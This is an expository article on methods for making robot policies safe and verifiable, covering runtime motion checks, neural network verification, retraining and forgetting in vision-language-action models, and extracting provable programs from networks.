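None of these recordings came from a neural policy. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from neural policies, but for a narrower specification, which limits contact between the robot and people. The policies were diffusion policies (neural networks that turn random numbers into a short series of motions) and SmolVLA, a small VLA. The software converts each series into a path. Up to a thousand times a second, it computes the space the arm could occupy before it stops and the space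 a person could reach in that time. For example, if a hand moves at most 2 meters per second and the arm needs 0.15 seconds to stop, the hand could be up to 30 centimeters from its last measured position.

The arm continues unless the two spaces overlap, in which case it brakes along its planned path using a stopping motion the software has already verified. For tasks that require contact, such as feeding a person with a fork, the software instead limits the energy of an impact, to a thousandth of a joule at the head. The guarantee assumes known limits on people's speed, measurement errors and how far the arm strays from its path.

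Each combination of policy and task had 30 trials on a real arm. Without the check, the robot broke the safety limits 56% of the time on average, and did so at least once in every trial. With the check, it never broke them. Task success was about the same, 79% without the check and 80% with it. The measured feeding trials used a printed face.

Braking along the planned path helps because the arm stays in positions like those in the policy's training data. Römer and colleagues compared this with a control barrier function, a mathematical filter that steers the arm away from danger. On a sorting task, the filter often pushed the arm into unfamiliar positions. The policy succeeded in 43% of trials with the filter and 80% with path braking.

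A neural policy can still collide often even when its motions are checked with formal guarantees. *VLSA* (2025) introduces AEGIS, a control barrier filter with theoretical safety guarantees that can be added to existing vision-language-action models (VLAs). *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) compares AEGIS with its own method. Across eight simulated settings from one task group, a VLA alone avoided collisions in 23% of trials on average. Adding AEGIS raised the average to 75%, but the rate in one setting was only 32%. The guarantee applies only within the filter's model, and *VLSA* leaves collisions involving the whole arm and fast-moving obstacles to future work.

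Some checkers are neural networks. They can estimate risks that nobody has written as a formula, but they can't certify a motion. The checker in *Pre-VLA* (2026) let through 2% of invalid actions in a benchmark test. In *CheckVLA* (2026), a network predicts what the camera should see during a motion, and the policy makes a new plan if the real images differ too much from the prediction. Its developers describe the method as "not a general safety guarantee".

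### What code policies can still offer

Output checks can verify individual motions whether they come from a code policy or a neural network such as a VLA. As Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) explain in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, existing proof tools for neural networks can't handle a network as large as a VLA. A motion check doesn't examine the network, so it can apply the same rule about collisions or grip force to a VLA and to a five-line program.

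But a motion check gives an engineer less information before deployment than model checking does. Model checking can show that the corrected patrol program will obey its rule in every run of the model. With a VLA behind a filter, the engineer knows that the filter should stop unsafe motions, but not how often it will have to. Corsi and colleagues add that the replacement motion may be safe but poorly suited to the task.

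Goals are also harder to check than safety when a policy plans only a short way ahead. LEAP checked complete recordings, so the verifier could check whether the ball ended up in the bowl. The policies in Römer and colleagues' real trials replanned from new images about every 0.2 seconds. A check can determine whether the next 0.2 seconds are safe, but the motion that would put the mug on the shelf hasn't been planned yet. Checking the goal would require predicting the rest of the motion, for instance in a simulator, and the result would depend on that prediction.

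### Writing the laws and the numbers

A safety rule such as an impact limit can serve many tasks, but LEAP needs a new family with its own goal for each task. The family can use only laws in the library, so without a law for how cloth bends, it can't include a physics row about how a shirt folds. An engineer can add a law but then has to rebuild the checker, and certificates that rely on the new law are meaningful only if it is accurate enough.

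Even with suitable laws, the numbers in a specification can be wrong. Fan and colleagues studied this by turning recorded robot demonstrations into Lean specifications with fixed rules, then testing whether other demonstrations of the same task passed. In three tasks, at least 99.5% did. Two other tasks involved containers whose size wasn't in the records, so the software estimated it from where the robot had released objects. When the estimate used three demonstrations, 87.3% of new demonstrations passed in one task and 66.7% in the other. With 100, about 98% passed in both. When the estimate from the first task was applied to episodes with different objects, only 88.2% passed.

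Fan and colleagues examined 58 rejected demonstrations. Of these, 40 had a value outside the permitted range, 15 were corrupt recordings, and three had badly timed labels. The robot had completed the task in all 28 that had video available. Most of the demonstrations were good, so this experiment mainly measures how often a specification rejects a valid motion, and it provides little evidence of how often one would accept a motion that fails.

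## Testing, verifying and retraining neural policies directly

A motion check can stop an unsafe output, but it can't show in advance how often a neural policy will produce one. Network verification is an attempt to prove, from the weights, that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a given range. A successful proof applies to the actual network that runs on the robot, whereas a proof about a program usually has to assume that functions such as `grasp` meet their contracts.

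### Bounding the output of a tiny network

Most networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose y is a speed in meters per second that must never exceed 1.2. Testing thousands of inputs would not rule out a violation at an untested one. Bound propagation applies interval arithmetic, which LEAP uses for motions, to the whole network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, as does the second. This shows only that y is at most 2, which is above the 1.2 limit, so the check is inconclusive.

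The true maximum is 1. The two differences have opposite signs, so only one ReLU can be positive at a time, but simple interval analysis bounds each ReLU separately. Splitting the input range tightens the bound. If x₁ is between 0 and 0.5, the first ReLU is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, which lowers the bound to 1.5. The other half also gives 1.5. Halving the range of x₂ as well creates four boxes, each with a bound of exactly 1, which proves the requirement for all inputs.

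Halving every input range gives 2ᵈ boxes for d inputs. Five inputs need only 32 boxes, but an image would need far too many. Verifiers therefore also use sloped lines as bounds. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, so

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

Here the inputs cancel, and a single pass gives the exact bound. In larger networks the lines give looser bounds, so verifiers combine them with splitting, but the work can still grow exponentially. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

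### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for advising aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and outputs five scores, and the lowest score determines the advice. Each network is tiny by current standards, with 300 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 parameters, but every neuron can be on or off, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 2 × 10⁹⁰). In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver that searches these combinations without trying them all. The original checks of the ACAS Xu rules took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

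Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers now settle all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds each. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them. It proved that the rule being checked holds in 139 queries and found an input that breaks it in the other 47. Such an input is as useful as a counterexample from model checking, because an engineer can replay it and see the bad advice.

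The competition also included much larger networks. The last column shows how many queries α,β-CROWN settled, by either a proof or a counterexample:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | the advice follows rules over ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | the output stays close to a simpler model | 60 of 60 |
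| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | the label stays the same when the camera moves slightly | 99 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | the label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | the label stays the same when one or more pixels change | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16 shows that a network's size alone doesn't rule out a proof, but the range of inputs matters as much as the number of parameters. For the indoor classifiers, that range can be a camera shift of only a hundredth of a millimeter, far less than the vibration of a working robot arm.

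The vision transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries unresolved. This is partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had removed the easy queries and allowed only 100 seconds for each remaining one. Transformers are also harder to bound because their attention layers multiply and normalize values, and these operations aren't piecewise linear as ReLU is. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 queries, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Because the team had also removed nearly all queries with counterexamples, a faulty verifier that always returned "proved" would have scored just as well.

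Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A formal result therefore depends on the verifier being correct, and the organizers want verifiers to eventually output proofs that other software can check. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second and gave no wrong answers.

### The distance to a vision-language-action model

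π0.5, a widely used VLA from Physical Intelligence, has about 2.7 billion parameters, according to *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026). It has about 200,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network and 20 times as many as VGG-16. In the paper's experiments, it took four color images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 602,112 input values. Most of its parameters are in transformers, which Marzari and colleagues list as an open challenge for policy verification, partly because transformers can use a history of varying length instead of a single input.

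The property to verify is also difficult to write when a policy takes camera images as input. Marzari and colleagues give an example for a controller with distance sensors. When an obstacle is directly ahead, "forward" must not get the highest score for any reading within the sensor noise. A few intervals describe those readings, but no comparable formula describes every image that contains a mug on a table. A property that lets each pixel change by up to 1/255 covers only images that look almost identical to one photograph.

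The taxiing controller in the competition avoids this problem with a second network, which generates images of the taxiway from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier joins this generator to the controller, so it has to cover ranges of only four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. It proved 59 of the 60 properties and refuted one. The proofs cover the controller only for images that the generator can produce. They establish that the controller's output stays near that of a simpler model, not that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. Engineers can then use the simpler model to study the aircraft's motion.

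### Bounding what happens over many steps

A policy's output changes its next input, so a robot can take an acceptable action at every step and still collide. Closed-loop reachability addresses this by bounding the set of states the robot could reach. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes software that alternates between bounding the controller's output over all current states and using the robot's equations of motion to bound the states at the next step.

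Suppose a gripper starts between 0.8 and 1 meter from a wall, and at each step the controller moves it half of the remaining distance. It never touches the wall. Simple intervals give a different picture:

| Step | True distance (m) | Interval bound (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.10 to 0.125 | −0.225 to 0.45 |

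At the first step, the controller moves the gripper by 0.4 to 0.5 meters. The interval calculation combines the shortest starting distance with the longest movement, although the gripper moves that far only from the farthest start. This error grows at every step, and after two steps the bound no longer rules out contact. Better methods keep the relation between distance and movement as a formula, so they can calculate that each new distance is half the old one.

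The systems in current research are larger than this example but still small. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tested a verifier called CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for networks that control simulated vehicles and machines. CLIPPER solved two problems that CORA, the strongest earlier method for this setting, did not: an airplane with 12 state variables and an attitude-control problem with six. CORA was faster on some of the others. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report on the 2026 competition in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

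Some proofs cover unlimited time by showing that the controller always decreases a function that measures how far the robot is from its goal state. Ladner and colleagues included 80 queries of this kind for a simulated quadrotor, with a network of only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80, and no other verifier proved any. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's physics with a small network trained to imitate it, so the proofs' reliability depends on how accurate that network is.

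*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) describes another approach, which works for networks of any size because it only queries the policy. The software starts from an initial state, queries the policy for the actions it might choose, adds the states those actions could lead to, and repeats. A model checker then uses the resulting states and transitions to compute the probability of a bad outcome. However, the states and actions must be discrete, and the policy can't have memory. Checking a simplified climbing game with 40,960 reachable states took 1,313 seconds.

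In that game, the probability of ever being hit by a falling object was 0 when the policy always took its most likely action, but 1 when it drew actions at random according to its own probabilities, as it had during training. Many VLAs, including π0.5, also start from random numbers each time they generate a motion, so a test with those numbers fixed could miss failures that occur in normal use.

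Closed-loop reachability analysis of a VLA in a kitchen would need a model of how every object responds to contact and what the cameras would then see. A proof for one network doesn't automatically extend to several networks run in sequence.

### Tests that change the scene

Without proofs, engineers have to rely on tests, and a VLA has no `grasp` function to call separately. They can instead change one part of a scene or instruction and specify how the robot's behavior should change. For the instruction "put the mug on the shelf", a small set of tests might look like this:

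| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The mug stands 10 centimeters farther left | the gripper goes to the new position |
| A bowl stands in the mug's place | the robot does not put the bowl on the shelf |
| The instruction becomes "set the mug on the shelf" | the result stays the same |
| The instruction names a bowl next to the mug | the bowl ends up on the shelf |

A policy that has memorized one motion can pass the original test every time and still fail the first, second and fourth of these. LIBERO-PRO exposes such policies by changing the narrow tasks and fixed environments of the original LIBERO benchmark. Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that a high benchmark score can come from memorized training configurations. Zhu and colleagues warn that developers often include standard benchmarks in a VLA's pretraining data, so a good score may reflect practice on the same tasks.

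Newer results on RoboDojo suggest that VLAs are particularly weak at following open-ended instructions. Simate-beta, the best VLA on the leaderboard that Hu and colleagues reproduce, succeeded in 28.0% of trials overall but in only 8.5% on tasks with open-ended instructions. The second-best VLA scored 27.4% and 6.1%. GPT-6 Astra, a general model that chooses tools, scored 22.5% overall and 31.0% with open-ended instructions. On the tasks where half of the layouts are randomized, Simate-beta scored 27.9%, about the same as its average. These categories contain different tasks, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than comparing tests that differ in only one respect.

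A tester who varies five features of a scene, with four values each, has 1,024 combinations to try. Running each combination once on a physical robot takes about 34 hours at two minutes per trial.

Scoring intermediate stages provides some of the information that unit tests do. In Zhu and colleagues' bowl-stacking task, the robot gets one point for bringing the gripper within 3 centimeters of the yellow bowl, one for lifting it, one for holding it above the green bowl, and one for leaving it stably stacked. If most trials score only one point, the problem is probably the lift. But those trials don't test the later stages, which the robot reaches only after a successful lift. An engineer could place the bowl in the gripper by hand and start from there, though the policy might behave differently when it starts from this unfamiliar scene.

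For small policies, software can map the inputs that lead to unsafe actions, which shows engineers where to collect more training data. Marzari and colleagues compare methods on a small network for aircraft collision avoidance. Mapping the unsafe region exactly took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling-based method covered 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. On a simulated flight-formation task, the sampling-based method took 66 seconds to cover about 90%.

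### Why retraining can change anything

Once tests reveal a fault, an engineer has to fix it without access to a line of code for that behavior. Suppose a very simple policy computes its grip force as

F = w₁m + w₂d

where m is an object's mass and d its width, in arbitrary units. The grip on a mug with m = 1 and d = 2 is too weak. A training step on this mug changes the weights in proportion to its features, say by 0.1 and 0.2, which raises the force on the mug by 0.5. A bottle with m = 2 and d = 1 uses the same weights, so its force rises by 0.4, although nobody trained on bottles. In fact, the force rises for every object, since mass and width are always positive. A programmer could have put the change behind `if object == "mug"`.

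Large networks have more capacity to keep behaviors separate, but ordinary training doesn't require them to. In an extreme example from *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), a model that understands images and text scored 88.87% on a test that asks whether objects appear in a picture, but only 0.04% after training solely on robot movements. Guessing on yes-or-no questions should give about 50%, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary image questions during training didn't prevent the damage.

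### What happened to π0.5

Hu and colleagues support their case for code with an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which π0.5's average score fell from 86.9 to 31.4 after training on five real-world tasks in a row. People recorded 500 demonstrations of each task by steering a physical robot arm. Zhu and colleagues then trained π0.5 for 4,000 steps on each task, starting from the weights left by the previous one. They let all the weights change and used no demonstrations of earlier tasks when training on a new one.

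The table shows the final scores, in the order of training. They range from 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

| Task | Separate model for each task | One after another | One after another, with replay | All tasks mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100 | 20 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Hang a cup | 97.5 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Press a button | 100 | 20 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Fold a towel | 52 | 32 | 96 | 92 |
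| Push a box | 85 | 85 | 95 | 95 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 | 82.6 |

The 86.9 is therefore the average of five separate models, and the loss within a single model was larger than the drop from 86.9 to 31.4. Zhu and colleagues report that scores on the first four tasks fell by an average of 81 points after the model had learned them. Those tasks ended with an average of 18, so the model must have scored about 99 on them right after training. In a second experiment, with five tasks that needed two arms, the final average was 38.3.

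Replay almost eliminated forgetting when one training batch in five came from a total of 100 saved demonstrations of old tasks. Saving only ten worked nearly as well. When one batch in twenty came from old tasks, scores on those tasks fell by 21 points on average. When half the batches did, performance on old tasks improved, but the model learned new tasks less well.

These results are also the best argument for shared weights. A model trained only on towel folding scored 52, while one that had first learned three other tasks and used replay scored 96. In a code policy, a better `grasp` function doesn't improve an unrelated folding function. With replay, π0.5 also scored 96.7 on folding a T-shirt with two physical arms, a kind of task that has been difficult for code policies.

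The right amount of replay depends on the tasks, and nobody can calculate it in advance. When the researchers alternated between one-arm and two-arm tasks, drawing 20% of batches from old demonstrations was no longer enough. Training on one arm suppressed the movements of the other. They raised the share to 30% and replayed two-arm tasks twice as often, which reduced the average loss over ten tasks to 2.7 points. Mixing all five one-arm tasks from the start, with the same number of training steps as replay, left button pressing at 33.3, a regression that an average can hide.

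Forgetting also depends on the type of training. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), VLAs forgot little when they learned tasks one after another by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. Forgetting became severe when they learned from demonstrations instead. The paper's explanation is that demonstrations push a model toward the recorded motions, however unlikely it was to produce them before, while reinforcement learning adjusts motions the model already produces.

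Zhu and colleagues doubt that such results carry over to physical robots. Simulated tasks are more alike than physical ones, and some earlier studies scaled the motor commands using data from all the tasks, including tasks the robot had not yet learned. No experiment here compares the two types of training on the same physical tasks.

### Repairs with a guarantee

None of these training methods guarantees that an old behavior will survive. One design that does, which Zhu and colleagues mention among earlier work, freezes the old weights and trains a small add-on network, called an adapter, for each new task. If the robot loads the old adapter for an old task, it performs the same computation as before, much as COAP's default-off parameters leave the old code in place. However, the robot then needs a way to choose the right adapter, and later training can't improve performance on old tasks.

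Engineers can also repair a network so that it provably obeys a rule. Suppose the tiny network from the beginning, whose maximum output is 1, must now stay at or below 0.8. Multiplying its output by 0.8 achieves this, but also slows the robot at inputs where nothing was wrong. A better repair adds one more ReLU:

y′ = y − ReLU(y − 0.8)

If y is at most 0.8, the added term is zero and the output stays the same. If y is larger, the result is exactly 0.8. This proves that the new rule holds for every input and that every acceptable output is unchanged. The repair is simple because the rule concerns only the output. A rule against picking up the bottle when the instruction names the mug would require a precise description of all the images that show a bottle.

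For harder rules on small controllers, a verifier can guide the training. The verifier searches for a violation, training corrects it, and the verifier searches again until it proves that none remain. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) is part of this line of work. The guarantee comes from the final proof, because training may fail or create new violations.

The competition includes a benchmark built with tools of this kind. It has 12 networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, each combining a controller, the equations of motion and a safety certificate. A certificate is a function that marks states from which the controller should keep the system safe forever. Each control task has one certificate from initial training and one from after further training. Three verifiers proved six of the certificates correct and found violations in the other six, which is consistent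 with further training having repaired the initial certificates.

Training can also make a network easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained for this purpose that labels 83.5% of small test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel leads to a wrong label. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design labeled only 57.2% of the photographs correctly, and there was a proof for only 35.5%.

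Each of these proofs holds for a single set of weights, so any later training invalidates it. An engineer can rerun the verifier on a retrained ACAS Xu network, but retraining a VLA means repeating the regression tests for every task the robot performs, because the new data may have affected any of them. If the policy is small, the engineer can also extract a program from the network, then verify and repair that program.

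## Replacing a neural policy with a program that can be proved and repaired

An engineer can use software to search for a short program or decision tree that imitates a trained network, prove properties of it, and run it on the robot in place of the network. The main experiments with this method date from 2018 to 2020 and involve small controllers, but they are still useful because they compare a program and a network on the same task.

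### A race car program found by imitation

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, extracted programs from networks that drive a simulated race car. Their method, PIRL, starts with a sketch, a template that fixes the general form of the program but leaves its numbers and conditions blank. The search fills in the blanks so that the program's outputs come close to the network's. Of the 29 available sensors, one acceleration program uses only the car's position on the track and its engine speed. In Python it would read:

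```python
target = 0.44 if abs(position) < 0.001 else 0.40
error = target - speeds[-1]
total = sum(target - s for s in speeds[-5:])
acceleration = 3.97*error + 0.01*total + 48.79*(speeds[-2] - speeds[-1])
```

Here `speeds` holds the recent engine-speed readings. Verma and colleagues proved that if these readings change by less than 0.006 in total over a short window, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The program is short enough to check this by hand. Switching between the two targets changes the command by at most 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 5 × 0.04, or about 0.16. Changes in the readings add at most (3.97 + 0.01 + 48.79) × 0.006, or about 0.32, for a total of about 0.48.

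This proof shows that the driving is smooth, but not that the car stays on the track. A second proof shows that every command stays within set limits, but those limits are wider than the range the simulator accepts, so they have no practical effect. Verma and colleagues don't report how long the proofs took, though they allowed the search up to 12 hours per program.

The programs were slower than the neural networks they imitated. A lap took 61.6 seconds instead of 54.3 on the easier track, and 158.9 seconds instead of 109.7 (45% longer) on the harder one. But without a network to imitate, the search did worse still. The program it found took 127 seconds per lap on the easier track, and it found none that finished the harder one.

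### Extracting a decision tree

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, produces decision trees. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy (the network in the first round, the latest tree after that) and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
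3. Draw a training sample from all the data, favoring states where a wrong action would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

After the last round, the software keeps the tree that performs best in validation. The first step matters because an imperfect tree soon reaches states that the network never would, and the data must include the right action for those states. PIRL has a similar step, and when Verma and colleagues left it out, the search found no program that could finish a lap.

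The weight of a state s in the third step is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a

where V(s) is the total reward expected when the network acts from s onward, and Q(s, a) is the reward expected if the policy first takes action a and the network acts after that. In the video game Pong, suppose the ball is far away, and the expected reward is 0.90 after the best move and 0.89 after the worst. The weight is 0.01. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values might be 0.90 and −1.00, for a weight of 1.90. The second state is 190 times as likely to enter the sample, so the tree spends its branches on decisions that matter. With this weighting, a tree of 769 nodes played Pong perfectly. Without it, a perfect tree needed 7,967.

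| Task | Nodes in the tree | Reward, tree and network | Property proved | Proof time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 and 200 | the pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 seconds |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | both perfect | the player never loses | under 5 seconds |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 and 21 | small input changes don't alter the action, at five states | under 3 seconds per state |
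| Simulated runner | 9,757 | 4,014 and 4,189 | none | |

The strongest result is for a simplified Pong in which a single player bounces a ball off the walls. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but a constraint solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues located the bad decision and added one node at the top of the tree to handle that region. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network didn't have this fault, so extracting the tree had introduced it, though nobody knows whether the network had other faults.

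The other proofs are narrower. The one for the pole covers ten steps of simplified physics, although a full trial lasts 200 steps. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the game, so they could check only how small changes in the tree's inputs affect its output. The network verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds to run the same check on a neural network at four of five states, and had no answer for the fifth within an hour. Newer network verifiers are much faster, so this comparison with the tree is out of date.

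Large trees also lose some of the appeal of programs. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can't work through a very deep tree unaided, although software can always list the conditions behind the tree's action.

### A proved program that overrides the network

An extracted program can also serve as a backup while the network stays in control. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for a simple program together with a region of states that the program provably never leaves. At each step, the software predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. It executes that action if the predicted state is inside the region, and the program's action otherwise.

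Suppose a cart must stay within 1 meter of the center of a rail. Its position is x, and an action a moves it to x + a. The program a = −x/2 halves the distance to the center at each step, so a cart that starts within 1 meter stays there. If the cart is at 0.9 and the network outputs +0.3, the cart would move to 1.2, so the program's action of −0.45 replaces the network's. If the cart is at 0.2, the same output would move it to 0.5, which is safe, so the cart uses the network's action. This keeps the cart within 1 meter without requiring a proof about the network.

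For harder systems, a solver looks for a polynomial E that describes the region. E must be positive in every unsafe state and zero or less in every starting state, and it must never increase while the program is in control. In this example, E(x) = x² − 1 works. If the solver can't find such a function for all starting states, the software tries a smaller set around one of them, then adds another program for the starting states not yet covered. It joins these programs in a chain of if-conditions, each with a proved region.

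Zhu, Magill and colleagues tested this on 15 control tasks with 2 to 18 state variables, using 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps for each task. The networks alone broke the safety rules in eight tasks, in up to 371 of the 1,000 runs, but no run broke them with the override. Finding and proving the programs took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes per task, and the checks added 2% to 21% to the running time. For a pendulum that had to stay within 23 degrees of upright, 65 overrides in five million decisions prevented all 60 unsafe runs.

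When the programs controlled the system alone, they took longer to settle in all 15 tasks, and in a driving task they needed 3.5 times as many steps as the protected network. Using the program only near the edge of the safe region therefore avoids most of the loss in performance.

The override also helps when the surroundings change. After researchers lengthened the pole on a cart by 15 centimeters, a network trained with the old pole failed in three of 1,000 runs. Producing a new program and proof took 239 seconds, while training networks of this size took at least 1,500 seconds. The guarantee depends on the equations of motion, though, so someone has to update them after every such change.

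### Repairing the rule that chooses a skill

The policies so far set speeds, forces or paddle moves directly. A selector makes fewer decisions, and its inputs are often meaningful quantities such as distances. *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2018) studies how to repair selectors that work in simulation but fail on a real robot. One robot in the study plays soccer using functions for going to, intercepting, catching and kicking the ball. Fixed thresholds determine when it switches between these functions, and the right values depend on factors such as carpet friction.

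A roboticist looks through the log of a failed run, marks a moment when the robot chose the wrong function, and enters the right one. The software turns each correction into an inequality about the thresholds. A constraint solver then minimizes

Σ wᵢ + Σ |δⱼ|

where δⱼ is the change to threshold j, and wᵢ is zero if the new thresholds satisfy correction i and a fixed penalty H if they don't. It thus looks for small changes that satisfy as many corrections as possible.

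Take the rule `if distance < d: kick()` with d = 80 millimeters. In two logged runs, the robot kept chasing the ball when it should have kicked, once from 95 millimeters away and once from 110. The corrections become

95 < 80 + δ and 110 < 80 + δ

Any δ above 30 satisfies both. If the solver works in steps of half a millimeter, it picks 30.5, and d becomes 110.5. The robot's choice changes only for balls between 80 and 110.5 millimeters away. Retraining the grip-force policy described earlier gave no such guarantee that the rest of its behavior would stay the same.

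Suppose the repaired robot kicks at a fast ball 100 millimeters away and misses. The longer version of this work, *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (2020), also accepts corrections for a switch that should not have happened. This correction requires the threshold d to be at most 100, but the earlier one requires it to be more than 110, so the solver has to leave one of them unsatisfied. The fault is that the rule ignores the ball's speed, and the repair can't add that condition because it only adjusts numbers.

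In simulation, a few corrections were often enough. A domain expert had 30 minutes to adjust the same thresholds by hand:

| Behavior | Corrections | Success before | After the expert's changes | After the solver's changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | 2 | 42% | 44% | 89% |
| Deflecting a pass | 3 | 1% | 65% | 80% |
| Docking with a charger | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The tests covered thousands of starting positions, so the repairs must have carried over to cases nobody had corrected. An exhaustive search over six of the goal-scoring thresholds also reached 89%, but it took 1,300 hours of computing time, compared with 10 milliseconds for the solver. The results also depended on which corrections were used. When Holtz and colleagues drew them at random from a set of 40, average success rose more gradually and peaked at 87% with 23 corrections.

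With the thresholds from simulation, a physical robot scored a goal in 24% of 90 trials. Three corrections raised this to 73%, and two more to 85%. A more complex program that the team had tuned for a competition succeeded in 75% of trials. With 90 trials each, chance could explain the gap between 85% and 75%, but not the improvement from 24%.

### Writing the whole selector from demonstrations

Two years later, the same researchers addressed the missing-condition problem with LDIPS, which writes the conditions as well as the numbers (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2020, *Robot Action Selection Learning via Layered Dimension Informed Program Synthesis*). It builds expressions from the robot's measurements, such as the distance to the ball or the ball's speed, and uses a solver to find thresholds that reproduce the demonstrated choices. If none work, it tries another expression. It skips expressions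 that mix units, such as a distance plus a speed, and those that give the same values as another expression on every demonstration. For goal scoring, skipping these reduced the number of candidates from 14,184 to 175.

Holtz and colleagues compared LDIPS with an LSTM, a neural network that can remember earlier inputs, on two soccer tasks and one driving task. They built the LDIPS programs using 10 to 20 demonstration runs. For goal scoring, those runs provided 750 examples, while the LSTM was trained on 778,408. When the LSTM was trained on only those 750 examples, its success rate fell from 78% to 25%. In the driving task, which involved passing slower cars, the program succeeded in 74% of attempts and the LSTM in 55%.

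They then moved the soccer selectors to a real robot and adjusted the programs' thresholds with ten more demonstration runs:

| Selector | Scoring: simulated, real, repaired | Deflecting: simulated, real, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | 89%, 42%, 70% | 86%, 70%, 78% |
| LDIPS program | 87%, 50%, 64% | 81%, 52%, 72% |
| LSTM | 78%, 48%, not repaired | 70%, 16%, not repaired |

Before the repair, the LDIPS program and the LSTM scored almost equally often on the real robot, and the program's success rate had fallen more in the move to that robot. The program's advantage in scoring came from the repair. Ten runs barely changed the LSTM's weights.

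The demonstrations came from the hand-written programs, which favors programs in this comparison because a program of the same general form was certain to fit them well. Demonstrations from people steering a robot by hand would be less consistent. Unlike today's large policies, the LSTM had no broad pretraining, so these numbers don't show how many demonstrations a VLA would need.

Neither study proves a safety property, although the selectors are small enough for model checking.

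### Whether programs generalize better

Several early papers reported that programs handle situations unlike those in training better than networks do. In PIRL's experiments, the programs finished laps on four new tracks, while the networks crashed on all of them. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) reran this experiment and two others. They suspected that the race car programs had succeeded because they drove slowly.

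They tested this by changing the reward during the network's training:

r = βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the car's distance from the center line. When the car points straight along the track, the reward becomes V(β − |d|). With the original β = 1, driving faster increases the reward as long as the car is less than 1 unit from the center line. Lowering β to 0.5 cuts that distance to half a unit, so the network learns to drive more cautiously.

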